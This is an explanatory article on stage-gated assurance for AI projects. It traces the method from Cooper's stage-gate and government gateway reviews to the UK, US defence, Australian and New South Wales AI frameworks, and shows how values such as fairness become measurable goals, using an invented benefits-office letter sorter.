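# Stage-gated assurance of AI projects: values goals, risk registers and evidence from development to operation

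## What stage-gated assurance is and where it comes from

Stage-gated assurance controls a project by splitting its life into stages and placing a review, called a gate, between one stage and the next. At each gate, the project team hands over documents and test results, and reviewers use this evidence to decide whether the project continues, goes back for rework, pauses or stops. Manufacturers have developed new products this way since the 1980s, and governments have run large construction and computer projects this way since about 2001. Since 2022, some governments have required a similar process for artificial intelligence (AI) projects, in which the team must also show that the system respects stated values such as fairness and privacy.

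### The parts and how they fit

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 40,000 letters a year, or about 160 each working day. Of these, 800 (2%) are urgent because, for instance, a tenant faces eviction on Friday or a parent has no money for food. Clerks open the post in order of arrival, so an urgent letter can wait for days behind routine ones such as address changes. The office wants an AI system that reads each scanned letter and moves the urgent ones to the front of the queue. The system would learn to recognise urgent letters from old ones that clerks have already labelled.

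A stage is a part of a project with its own purpose, and a gate separates each stage from the next. The letter-sorting project might have a design stage, then a pilot in which the system sorts real post while clerks still read everything, then live operation.

Assurance means gathering and judging evidence so that other people have grounds to trust a system, or not to. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. Communication is easy to forget, but a developer who tests the letter sorter without sharing the results gives nobody else a new reason to trust it.

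A values goal is a written statement of what a value requires of a specific system, with a measure and an owner. "The system shall be fair" is only a principle. A values goal for the letter sorter might be to find urgent handwritten letters as reliably as urgent typed ones. The measure would be the share of urgent letters found in each group, and the owner might be the head of the post room.

The risk register is a running list of what could go wrong, with a rating, a control, an owner and a status for each entry. One entry for the letter sorter would be that the scanner garbles handwriting and the system then misses urgent letters. The control might be that a clerk reads every letter the scanner cannot read. An evidence template is a standard form that specifies what a team must record and show at a gate. For the letter sorter, this would include how many handwritten letters the testers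 used, who decided which were urgent, and how many of the urgent ones the system missed.

The goals state what must be true of the system, the register lists the risks to meeting them, and the completed templates record the evidence, which reviewers judge at the gate. If any one part is missing, the others are much less useful. If reviewers learn that the system misses one in ten urgent handwritten letters but have no goal to compare this with, they can only argue about whether it is good enough. Without a gate, a team can document its goals, risks and evidence and still launch a system that doesn't meet the goals.

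### Cooper's stage-gate system

The name and the classic form of the gate come from Robert Cooper, now professor emeritus at McMaster University in Canada. Early in his career, Cooper studied how project teams in some leading companies took very successful products from idea to launch, and recorded their methods as a kind of playbook. The term first appeared in print in 1988, as Cooper (2026) recalls in *Stage-Gate®*. It became widely known through his article *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990). Most product development processes now used in industry build on that article, according to Bergmann and Smolnik in *Structuring and managing the new product development process*.

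In the current version, an idea passes through five stages: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. A gate precedes each stage, and all gates have the same structure. The team brings deliverables that management has specified in advance, such as research findings, technical results and an updated plan. Senior managers then judge the project against criteria for readiness (is it mature enough for the next stage?) and business value (is it still worth doing?). Bergmann and Smolnik also separate the criteria that a project must meet from those that it should meet. The gate's output is normally one of four decisions: Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle. Recycle means that the team reworks the project and comes back.

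A Go also commits money and people to the next stage. The managers at the gate control those resources, so a project that fails there has nothing to continue with. Cooper compares this to a poker game in which the bets grow as the players see more cards. The early stages are cheap, when the team knows little, and it should know a lot more before it starts the expensive ones.

NASA held reviews between project phases in the 1960s, but by Cooper's account these checked only whether an engineering project was ready to proceed, not whether it was still worth doing. The stage-gate method, which Cooper invented, added the power to cancel a project at a review. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (1994), Cooper was already criticising his own method as too slow and too bureaucratic.

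Cooper cites a 2010 benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms that develop new products used some form of stage-gate, and a later worldwide survey that put the share using stage-gate or a similar process at about 54%. These figures measure adoption rather than effectiveness. Cooper also reports shorter development times and higher success rates, but he owns the trademark in Canada and Europe and advises companies on the method, so his claims about its results call for some caution. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, 2026) gives a less favorable account. It reports that only 30% of the projects firms approve for development succeed in the market, and that teams in many firms came to treat passing the gate as the goal, polishing slide decks when they could have been talking to customers.

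Cooper and Zhao mention that firms now also run versions of stage-gate for AI deployment projects. The structure carries over easily, but the criteria do not, because Cooper's gates exist to protect the firm's money. Readiness and business value do not cover what happens to people who never bought the product and have no say in whether to use it, such as everyone who writes to the benefits office.

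### Gateway reviews of government projects

Governments adopted gates in response to expensive failures. On 20 February 2001 the British finance ministry, HM Treasury, launched the Gateway process for major, complex or novel projects in construction, computing and other fields. Its procurement arm, the Office of Government Commerce, ran the process. HM Treasury's *New Government procurement technique will save millions for front line services* (2001) lists five gates. Reviewers check the business case at the first gate, the procurement method at the second and the award of the contract at the third. At the fourth they check whether the project is ready to go live, and at the fifth, some time afterwards, whether it has delivered the promised benefits. A team of experienced people from outside the project carries out each review in four or five days.

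The Treasury wrote that pilots on projects worth about £3 billion had identified potential savings of up to £150 million, and that it expected savings of £500 million a year within three or four years. These figures were the Treasury's own, published when it launched the scheme. It also described the techniques as proven in the private sector, without naming Cooper or anyone else. The scheme clearly resembles stage-gate, but the press release does not show that it was derived from it.

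Unlike Cooper's gatekeepers, Gateway reviewers do not control a project's funding. They write a report for the senior responsible owner (the named official who answers for the project) and then leave. What happens next depends on that official and on whoever else sees the report.

The method spread from Britain to the Australian state of Victoria, and from there to the Australian federal government and New South Wales. *Policy Transfer and Policy Success* (2013) traces this spread over the decade to 2010. Some of the best evidence on how the method fared comes from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which examined the first five years of federal reviews. These were 150 reviews of 46 high-risk projects worth more than $17 billion, about three quarters of them computing projects. ANAO's *Administration of the Gateway Review Process* is favourable on the whole. It found that officials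 in charge of projects valued the reviews and that the finance department had put the process in place effectively. But of the nine projects that had passed through every gate by then, at least three had finished late, over budget or with less than the government had paid for. Nine projects is a small sample, and nobody can know how they would have gone without reviews, but the results show that passing every gate does not guarantee a project's success.

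Each review ends in a red, amber or green rating. From late 2008, a run of bad ratings triggered a warning to senior officials and sometimes to the minister, and the auditors found that agencies then deferred many more reviews. Agencies had asked to defer about one review in 20 before the change, but afterwards they deferred almost half of all reviews at least once, commonly until they felt confident of the rating. Some projects also repeated a gate and received a better rating. About a fifth of ratings had been red, but there were none after the finance department changed the definition of the colours in 2009. The ANAO doubted that project management had improved that much, because other government reviews suggested otherwise.

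### How ethics principles joined the gates

By 2020 governments had plenty of AI principles but few procedures for applying them. The UK government later explained that principles describe "what" a system should achieve, while assurance techniques and standards help organisations work out "how". New South Wales tried to close this gap by publishing an AI strategy and an ethics policy in 2020 and, in March 2022, an assurance framework that its agencies had to use. The state was the first government in the world to mandate such a framework for AI, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government*.

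Weeks before the announcement, the state's Ombudsman had revealed that Revenue NSW, which collects the state's debts, had unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts between 2016 and 2019, iTnews reported in *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*. In some cases the system emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people, with no human overseeing it.

The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* turns five mandatory principles (community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, accountability) into 25 questions, which teams must answer at every stage of a project and periodically once the system is in use. Most answers come with an instruction. For example, a team must say whether it has suitable performance targets, including targets for fairness. If it has none and the system acts on live data, the project pauses until it does. If the team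 never considered an alternative without AI, it may not proceed. If nobody can answer a question, it counts as a medium risk and the project must begin with a pilot.

At the end the team counts its residual risks, those that remain after the controls are in place, and the project continues as it is, continues with extra controls, or stops. Four officials complete the assessment or confirm its result. They are responsible for how staff use the system's output, the project's outcomes, technical performance and the data, and no one person may hold all four roles. The letter sorter would probably fall in the middle of the scale, since it makes recommendations for people to act on and a mistake could hurt someone. The office would then need legal advice specific to the project and would have to run a pilot first.

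Cooper's Go, Hold and Kill decisions are recognisable here, with public values in place of the business case. But the 2022 framework was a weaker gate than either of its predecessors. It was a self-assessment, and only projects above $5 million, those with money from a particular state fund and those with medium or higher residual risk had to go to a central review body. An agency could decline that body's recommendations if it recorded its reasons.

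The two lines began to merge in 2024, when the state started building its AI assessment into the gateway scheme it already ran for digital projects, as Digital NSW's *What's new digital assurance framework and AI assessment framework* describes. Digital NSW's *Gate 1 Review* (2024), a guideline for reviewers at an early gate, puts questions about the use of AI and its risks in the same list as questions about worst cases and the cost of managing risk. The state has since redesigned the AI framework, and in August 2026 it replaced the underlying ethics policy, as Gliddon (2026) reports in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*.

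### Why AI strains the method

A gate works best when the thing under review does not change. An engineer can check the drawings of a bridge against the load it must carry, and a programmer can read the rule by which an ordinary program sorts letters. Gates suit AI systems poorly. Under the definition that OECD countries adopted in 2023, which the Australian Department of Finance reproduces, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment.

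The benefits office's system learns which letters are "urgent" from the clerks' old labels, including their mistakes, rather than from a written rule. If the clerks tended to overlook urgent letters in poor handwriting, the system will probably overlook them too, and reviewers won't find this written anywhere in the pack of evidence. They have to judge the system by how it handles test letters, and those tests are only as good as the letters in them. The NSW Government therefore has teams rate the risk that training data differ from the data the system will receive in use.

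The same software can also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. If the clerks treat the sorter's ranking as a hint and still skim the whole pile by evening, an eviction notice it misses is delayed by only a few hours. But suppose management, pleased with the pilot, halves the post room staff, and unflagged letters wait three weeks. The code is the same, but the approval from the last gate now covers a situation its reviewers never saw. The NSW framework treats how people use a system as the main thing that determines its risk, and warns that a change of setting can have unintended consequences.

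An AI system's performance can also change after approval. The framework notes that systems that keep training on new data can quickly move outside their performance thresholds, and it recommends weekly checks where the remaining risk is moderate and monthly checks where it is low. A system that never retrains can get worse too, because the post changes when a new benefit starts, a new form arrives, or people describe their troubles in words the old letters did not contain. The British gateway of 2001 had one review before going live and another to check whether the project had delivered its benefits, and a sorter could go wrong between them and stay wrong for months. Ordinary software also changes after release, and buildings get new tenants, so AI systems differ only in degree, though the difference is large.

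Cooper and Zhao would adapt gates to a fast-moving world by making a "conditional Go" the default, under which a project moves ahead unless there is a good reason to stop, and the firm learns from rapid tests and from customers. This is sensible for a company with a new gadget, since the company bears most of the loss from a bad guess. At the benefits office, a bad guess mostly harms the tenant whose letter went to the bottom of the pile, and the NSW framework cautions that even testing can do real harm when a system makes decisions that matter. The office can still learn by doing if its clerks keep reading every letter during the pilot, flagged or not, until they know how many urgent ones the system misses.

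## How schemes divide a project into stages

A natural place for a gate is the day the benefits office's clerks stop reading every letter, because the system's mistakes matter much more from then on. Schemes differ on where the other gates should go. In a British model they fall mainly where more people come to depend on the system, and in a US military toolkit they fall between one kind of work and the next. The Australian federal government listed stages on its assessment form but later removed the list.

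### Four stages in the UK model

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) is a reference model for running AI in public services, hosted by the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). It has four stages: pilot, managed beta, beta and live. A beta is a version of software that people use before its developers consider it finished. Each stage has a question, a list of evidence and a set of possible decisions.

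| Stage | Question | Some of the evidence | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Is this a valid use of AI, and can the team identify the risk? | Prototype results, a log of the kinds of failure, a first risk register, a comparison with a manual or rule-based alternative | Prepare a managed beta, change direction, stop |
| Managed beta | Can the service work safely with limited users under controlled conditions? | Tests on representative cases, a privacy assessment, fairness and accessibility tests, a plan for switching back | Go on to beta, fix, pause |
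| Beta | Can it work safely with real users under controlled conditions? | A performance dashboard, a record of a rehearsed switch back, instructions for incidents | Prepare to go live, fix, pause |
| Live | Can it run safely at scale, even when the AI degrades, fails or changes? | Live dashboards, audit logs, a fallback if the supplier fails | Go live, go live in part, delay, reassess |

In the pilot, the letter-sorting team would run a prototype on old letters and compare it with something simpler, such as a search for words like "eviction" and "bailiff". If the search finds nearly as many urgent letters, the project could end there. Assessors also ask what would make the team stop or redesign the project. This question is most useful before the results come in, because a team that sets its threshold afterwards can choose one the prototype has already met. Schemes use different names for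 similar stages. The benefits office's own "pilot", in which the system sorts real post while clerks read everything, would count as a managed beta or a beta in this scheme.

CDDO lists stopping as a possible decision only at the first gate. At later gates a team can fix, pause, delay or reassess, but there is no equivalent of Cooper's Kill. A department could presumably still cancel a project at any time, but reviewers who find at the beta gate that the sorter is no better than a word search would have to call their decision a pause. Some of the evidence for the last gate, such as live dashboards and records of quarterly re-certification, can exist only once the system is in service. That gate is therefore partly a launch decision and partly a review that the department repeats for as long as the system runs.

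The wording leaves it unclear how binding the model is. CDDO sets out seven "mandatory commitments" for every department and forbids departments to loosen certain minimum test scores without a central board's approval. But CDDO links to the model from *AI Technology Enablement*, a web page marked as an alpha version and "not an official GOV.UK page". According to notices on the page, it is only for developing content for future publication, and its content may change.

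The model also reads like a draft, because its requirements for the lowest-risk systems conflict. The seven commitments apply whatever the risk, and they include a named senior responsible owner and completed privacy and equality assessments. Yet CDDO's table of controls requires only a product owner and a legal screen for the lowest-risk systems. The model is best treated as a detailed proposal, in which "mandatory" describes how the rules would work if the government adopted them.

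### Seven stages in the US defence toolkit

CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) came from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in November 2023. It combines questions for project teams with software tools that help to answer them. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* arranges the work in seven stages:

1. Intake: the team looks up lessons from earlier projects, finds the relevant laws, talks to the people affected and pins down the intended use.
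2. Ideation: it sets requirements, weighs ethical trade-offs and writes "statements of concern", short summaries of risks or opportunities that it then follows for the rest of the project.
3. Assessment: it explores the data and asks whether AI suits the task.
4. Development or acquisition: it builds or buys the system.
5. Testing: it checks, among other things, how the system copes with disturbances.
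6. Integration and deployment: it runs trials in working conditions, trains users and sets up procedures for incidents.
7. Use: it monitors and retrains the system, plans its retirement and records lessons for the next team.

Three of the seven stages come before anyone builds anything. At the benefits office, the team would examine the clerks' old labels in the third stage and might notice then that urgent letters in poor handwriting are often labelled "routine". Finding the problem at this stage takes little work. In the British layout, the team looks at its data in the pilot, alongside a prototype. This takes more work but can reveal problems that nobody would spot by reading labels, such as a scanner that turns handwriting into nonsense.

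Some of the questions are labelled GATE. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* says teams should settle these before going on to the next stage, but elsewhere says only that moving on before then is "not recommended". Projects often have to define the test themselves, including the measure and the threshold, because they know their own field best. CDAO left for a future version a tool to establish who is responsible for setting and passing the gates. In the released version, a team could choose its own threshold, decide that it had met it and carry on. These gates are therefore closer to reminders than to the reviews Cooper described, in which managers could withhold funding.

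The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority. CDAO argues that the paperwork helps with reviews that do have authority, including the authorisation a system needs before it may operate and reviews under the directive on autonomous weapons, which requires projects to show how they plan to follow the department's AI ethics principles. A team that expects such a review has a practical reason to fill in the forms, but whether other teams do so depends on their own willingness.

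The department has since shifted its priorities towards speed. In September 2025 Johnson (2025), then its chief of responsible AI, was still extending the toolkit and presented a "Rapid Deployment" version with only the most essential questions. Four months later the department, by then renamed the Department of War, issued an AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy requires new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not found in statute, and orders CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line.

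Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counts responsible AI among the "blockers" to be removed. The memo is less direct. Its list of blockers includes testing, evaluation and certification, but responsible AI has a separate heading. There the Secretary rejects "ideological" tuning of models and requires contracts to permit any lawful use. The entry about testing is probably more serious for anyone relying on gates. A team in a hurry can ignore a voluntary toolkit without a waiver.

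The toolkit was still available in 2026, under the name AI Assurance Toolkit. Earlier that year, CDAO had advertised help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". After the name change, it mentioned only potential risks, though it still referred to the department's ethical principles. The *AI Assurance* page on CDAO's main website contained only the words "Coming Soon". According to the announcement in Soldier Systems' *Archive for the ‘AI / ML’ Category*, the office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 and promised that existing programmes would continue. It is unclear how many projects use the toolkit, because CDAO gives no number on the page that offers it.

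### What became of Australia's stages

In late 2024, 21 Australian federal agencies volunteered to test a draft assessment form from the Digital Transformation Agency. Officials ticked one of six stages for their project: early experimentation; design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; or retirement. They had to review the assessment whenever the project moved to another stage or its scope, function or setting changed significantly.

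Early experimentation was exempt from assessment only if it met all five conditions in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information*. The work could not commit the agency to going ahead, take up significant time or resources, risk harming anyone, add to privacy or security risks, or produce anything that would feed into policy advice, services or regulatory decisions.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* covers 43 assessments from the trial, most of them of simple, low-risk projects. Fourteen went beyond the opening risk questions, and none of those reached the end of the form. No project changed stage in the three months available, so the trial did not test whether a review at each change of stage was useful or practical.

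The current version of the tool, 1.0, dated 1 December 2025, no longer lists stages. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's 12-section *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), teams instead keep a log of reviews and revise their answers when data sources, functions or user groups change. The accompanying policy now sets the timing. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, agencies start the assessment at the design stage, finish it before deployment, and check it again after any "material change" in the system's scope, use or operation. This amounts to one firm gate just before launch and a continuing duty to recheck the assessment afterwards. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, agencies must have the requirement in place by 15 December 2026 and have until 30 April 2027 to deal with systems already in use.

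A move from one stage to the next is a crude trigger for a review. If the benefits office halved its post room staff, the risk would rise sharply even though the sorter stayed in "operation and monitoring". A review triggered by "material change" should cover this case, but somebody has to notice the change and be willing to call it material, whereas anyone can see that a project has moved from testing to deployment.

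The Digital Transformation Agency's current policy keeps the exemption for experiments but drops the conditions about resources and about how people use the results. An agency that is likely to go ahead with a project should still apply the policy while experimenting. The letter-sorting team would probably lose the exemption on its first day if it worked with real letters, because they contain names and details of illnesses and debts. It could keep the exemption for a while by using invented letters, but it would learn less from them.

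Australian guidance still divides projects into stages, but now does so in other documents. Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector* describes the government's technical standard for AI, which has eight stages in three phases (discover, operate and retire). The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI transition stages and dimensions* has three stages (proof of concept, pilot and production). Under it, failure is "acceptable and expected" in a proof of concept but must be rare in production. Because the assessment isn't tied to one set of stages, agencies can keep their own ways of running projects. However, a team that follows all of these documents has to work out for itself how their stages correspond.

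### Risk tiers

Schemes assign each system to a risk tier based on how much harm it could do, and the tier sets how much evidence the team must produce. This way, a team building a tool to search the staff handbook doesn't have to produce four gates' worth of evidence. The British model has four tiers, and CDDO lists typical uses and controls for each.

| Tier | Typical uses | Fairness | Accountability | Route for complaints |
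|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Searching non-personal content, internal lookups | Awareness of bias | Product owner | Email |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | A screen for bias | Senior responsible owner | Help channel |
| R3, high | Benefits triage, case prioritisation, advice with real consequences | Tests on sub-groups | Assurance board | Defined appeal |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, vulnerable groups | External audit | Board, with a minister informed | Statutory appeal and ombudsman |

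Minimum test scores also rise with the tier. The largest step is between R2 and R3. Every project at R3 or above needs a board's approval, while a team at R2 or below can deploy without a separate board review if its project follows a pre-approved pattern.

The letter sorter belongs in R3, since benefits triage and case prioritisation are both on CDDO's list of examples. The office would have to validate the system formally, consult panels of experts, red-team it (try hard to mislead or misuse it), keep a person involved, and observe periods when nobody may change the system, perhaps during the weeks when a new benefit starts. It is unclear whether the office would also have to re-certify the sorter every quarter. CDDO reserves this for R4 in its description of the tiers, but its evidence list for live services also includes R3.

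The sorter arguably belongs in R4 too, because a parent with no money for food is clearly part of a vulnerable group. It stays in R3 because it only changes the order in which clerks read the post. If staff cuts left unflagged letters waiting for weeks, that order would determine who gets help in time, and R4 would be hard to avoid.

Because so much work depends on the tier, it matters who chooses it. CDDO makes the service or product owner accountable for the choice, and the same person is responsible for getting the system live. The owner could truthfully describe the sorter as a tool that helps staff work through their post faster, which would fit R2, the tier CDDO calls "Staff productivity".

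Honest officials also find the rating difficult. In the Australian trial, 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a challenging part of the form, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. Officials had to rate each risk after allowing for controls, including ones that were only planned, so each rating combined a guess about the harm with a guess about how well the controls would work. They rated only two of the 43 projects high-risk. Most of the projects were simple, but the agency also thought it possible that officials unfamiliar with AI had rated some risky systems as low. The current form deals with part of the problem by asking first for the inherent risk, which is the risk before any new controls, and only later for the residual risk, so promised controls can no longer lower the initial rating.

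### The redesign in New South Wales

New South Wales went further and automated the rating. Digital NSW acknowledges that the state's original AI framework took upwards of 40 hours to complete and needed a lot of expert input even for trivial uses. In the new one, a team answers 16 questions about, for example, how far the system acts on its own, what data it uses and which decisions it influences. Built-in scoring then produces a rating of low, medium or high. Digital NSW says this takes 15 minutes, while NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* says it takes less than 30.

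These times aren't quite comparable with the old 40 hours. The quarter of an hour covers only the first part of the assessment. Higher-risk projects go on to a second, much more detailed part, and neither announcement gives a time for it. A public chatbot that helps people apply for services would score high, so it would need privacy, security and legal reviews and would go to the state's AI Review Committee. The letter sorter would probably score high too, since it reads sensitive details and influences how soon people get help, so its team might save very little time overall. The large savings go to the many small projects that used to fill in the same form as the high-risk ones.

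Speed is one of several gains. A team can run a 15-minute check while the project is still an idea and easy to change. The team also reports facts it knows, such as whether the system handles personal data, instead of estimating harms it may never have thought about. Participants in the federal trial said officials filling in the form "don't know what they don't know", and a scored questionnaire suits such people better than an open question about risk. Two agencies with the same kind of system should also get the same answer, which self-assessment could not guarantee.

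Shortening the form could mean that people think less carefully about their projects. In about two thirds of survey responses from the federal trial, participants said the assessment had found risks that existing processes would have missed, and in 41% they said it had changed the project. These figures are rough because the survey was small and the participants were volunteers, but most of them had spent between one and five days on the form. Sixteen quick answers seem unlikely to prompt as much reconsideration. Digital NSW says the old framework's deeper questions are still there and appear when a project needs them, but a project that scores low by mistake never reaches them.

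A scoring rule also repeats its mistakes across the whole state, whereas an official who underrates the risk of one chatbot lets only that chatbot through. Teams will learn which answers lead to the long form, and may start to describe the letter sorter as recommending an order rather than deciding who waits. The best protection would be for experts to re-rate a sample of projects without seeing the scores. The state's announcement mentions extensive testing across several agencies but gives no figures on how often the scoring and the experts agreed.

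### Gates and iterative development

Software teams rarely work through stages in order, and AI teams do so even less often. The people building the sorter would train it, find that it misses letters about unpaid heating bills, correct some labels, train it again and discover a new problem. A sequence of stages suggests that testing follows building and that neither is repeated. The Digital Transformation Agency's draft form already warned that its stages were "not necessarily sequential".

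In *MQG4AI*, Elia, Lopez and colleagues (2025) try to design gates for this way of working. Each gate is a structured record of a design decision, the risks it addresses and the knowledge behind it. Developers revisit the record as the system and the state of knowledge change, and they repeat the cycle of finding, judging and reducing risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. The approach fits how developers work, but a gate that stays open to revision is more like good documentation than a decision. Somebody still has to decide on a particular day whether the sorter may handle real post. So far Elia and colleagues have illustrated the method on one technical guideline, for judging explanations of a model's output, so it is not yet clear whether it would help a benefits office.

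A simpler answer is to attach gates to releases. Suppose the sorter's team releases a new version every two weeks, or 26 a year. A single review before launch examines one of these and reveals little about the others. If every version has to pass a check before it replaces the last one, the team can iterate freely between checks, and no version reaches the public unexamined. These checks have to be quick. The slowest assessment in the Australian trial involved more than 20 officials and took over 20 working days, by which time this team would have released two more versions.

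CDDO scales such checks by tier. At R3, a new version of a team's own model handles 5% of the work at first, then 25%, then all of it, and staff can switch it off at any point. This limits the damage a bad version can do, but it would reveal very little about how a new version of the letter sorter handles urgent letters. At 5%, the new version would get eight of the 160 letters that arrive each day. Since 2% of letters are urgent, it would handle only about three urgent ones in a month. The office would learn far more by running each version on a fixed set of several hundred old urgent letters before release, which takes minutes once the set exists.

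Checks on releases can't replace gates between stages, because some of the most important changes happen without a release. If an organisation uses AI to flag letters and then cuts its post room staff, an automatic test on old letters would still pass. Finding the problem would take a review of who now reads the unflagged letters, and how soon.

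## Turning values into goals that can be checked

An automatic test on old letters can stop a bad version of the sorter only if somebody has already defined "bad". That is easy for speed or cost, but a value such as fairness requires a series of decisions that most ethics guidance leaves to the reader. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) cites research which found that 75% of ethical frameworks contain only general principles, and that more than 80% offer little or no information about applying them.

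### From fairness to five percentage points

Suppose the benefits office receives 40,000 letters a year, 30,000 in English and 10,000 in other languages. Most of the old letters that the sorter learns from are in English, so the team worries that it will serve people who write in other languages worse. The team could turn this worry into a values goal as follows.

| Step | The office's answer |
|---|---|
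| Name the value | Fairness |
| Say who is affected | People who write in a language other than English, and their families |
| State what the value requires here | An urgent letter reaches a clerk equally fast in any language |
| Choose a measure | Accuracy (the share of letters the sorter labels correctly) for each language group |
| Set a threshold | Accuracy differs by no more than 5 percentage points between language groups |
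| Name an owner | The head of the post room |
| Choose the gate | Before the pilot, using old letters, and before live operation, using letters from the pilot |

Stating what the value requires takes most of the judgement. "Fair" could also mean that the office gives extra help to people who struggle to write, in which case the team would need a different measure.

The threshold comes from CDDO, which allows an accuracy gap of at most 5 points between protected groups in an R3 system such as benefits triage. The limit is 15 points for R1, 10 for R2 and 3 for R4. Language is not a protected characteristic in British law, but nationality and ethnic origin are, and they often correlate with language.

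A threshold can also be a ratio. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The two kinds of threshold can give different results. If the sorter flags 5% of English letters and 3% of the others, the gap is only 2 points, but the second rate is 60% of the first. A limit on the gap in points can be very lenient when what is being counted is rare, as urgent letters are.

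A goal's owner needs the power to fix a failure. The head of the post room can't retrain the sorter, but can have clerks read every letter in a language it handles badly. Naming the gate where a goal will be checked helps prevent the team from forgetting it. All ten questions about value alignment in CDDO's *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3* belong to planning and design, so a team could answer them well and never compare the answers with a test result.

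### Finding out which values matter

The office began with fairness, which is on nearly every list of AI principles. Value sensitive design begins instead with the people affected. Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed this approach since the 1980s in the study of how people use computers. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) summarises the three kinds of investigation it combines. The conceptual work is to identify the people concerned and their situation, the empirical work is to find out what they need and value, and the technical work is to examine how the design supports or violates those values.

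Some of the people concerned never use the system. At the benefits office, the clerks use the sorter, but the tenant facing eviction has the most to lose from it and may not know it exists. Sadek and colleagues cite a review of 27 responsible AI toolkits, which found that the toolkits urge teams to involve such people but give little help in finding them.

Talking to the people who will be affected by a system can change which values a project puts first. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe students in Vienna who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group read a list of principles and named privacy as the most important ethical issue. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers, and concluded that helpfulness, such as getting an assistant quickly, mattered most. The comparison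 is suggestive but weak, because the groups differed both in reading the list and in visiting the shop, and either could explain the different answers.

What people say they value is not always a good guide to what a team should design for. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that some people find it important to treat other races or genders differently, which does not make discrimination a moral value. A team therefore has to ask for reasons. If the clerks want letters in unfamiliar languages put at the bottom of the pile because they take longer, the team should record this as a staffing problem rather than a value to design for.

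The approach also produces more values than anyone can test. In three case studies that Spiekermann and Winkler report, participants named 16 to 19 values each on average, and students studying a telemedicine start-up listed 54 ways its platform might violate a value and 63 values it might promote. A team has to group the values and rank the groups before it writes any goals.

### From a value to a requirement

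Van de Poel proposes a values hierarchy with values at the top, norms that specify what a value requires in a given setting in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. For the sorter, fairness leads to the norm that urgent letters get equal attention in any language, which leads to the 5-point limit. A team can also work upwards by asking what each requirement is for. If nobody can explain why the sorter needs to store the writer's date of birth, the team should probably drop that requirement.

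Before moving down the hierarchy, the team has to decide what it means by the value. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need to be able to choose who sees their data and to change their minds. If it means that information should go only where people would normally expect it to, a doctor may see medical data but an employer may not. Each meaning leads to a different app, so a goal that says only "respect privacy" is not specific enough.

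IEEE 7000, a standard the engineering association IEEE completed in 2021, formally links values to engineering. Its "ethical value requirement" states what the technology or the organisation must do to uphold a value. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, easy and informed consent requires information that is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". They also recommend adding testable thresholds. This example needs one because reviewers can't check "comprehensible" until somebody specifies how many laypeople must understand the text.

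Some requirements have nothing to do with software. The fashion shop's tracking app wouldn't help unless the shop hired enough staff to answer calls, and the benefits office may need a translator more than a better model. Each value, requirement, threat and control has a number in a document called the Value Register, so a reader can trace a feature back to the reason for it. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the work but, according to the standard, is not "the person in charge of ethics", because managers and developers share that job.

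Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so there is reason to be cautious about the article's more enthusiastic claims, such as that the method detects ten times more potential harms than ordinary development. But the article also reports that at a telemedicine company that had already fixed its business purpose, managers were reluctant to change it in response to the ethical findings. The values work therefore belongs before the first gate, while the office can still decide to hire a clerk instead of buying a sorter.

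### Logs and declared values

The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide for Britain's Department for Business and Trade, starts from six principles: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. A project team picks the relevant principles and loosely defines each one. It then breaks each principle into "core attributes" and turns these into tasks at particular points in the project. Fairness might become non-discrimination in one project and equal access to a service in another. For the sorter, non-discrimination concerns how it ranks letters in different languages, while equal access concerns whether people know they may write in their own language.

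The process log indexes the important decisions and the reasons for them. It also records who was involved, when someone must follow up, and the main questions and answers from the team's ethical discussions. Someone who joins the project two years later can use it to find out why the office chose 5 points.

Many of the guide's examples are tasks, such as setting aside time for future users to raise concerns or removing jargon from documents. These tasks are useful, but a team can complete all of them and still have an unfair sorter. The log is best used as evidence that people thought about fairness. To check whether they achieved it, the team also needs a measure and a threshold.

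*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) puts more weight on checking. Its procedure, written for the draft of the EU's AI Act, has 40 items across five stages, from design to retirement. For the first items, a senior manager must say whether the organisation has defined its values, published them, explained them to staff and named someone to ensure that its AI systems follow them. The project manager then assesses the particular system against the values and sets performance criteria.

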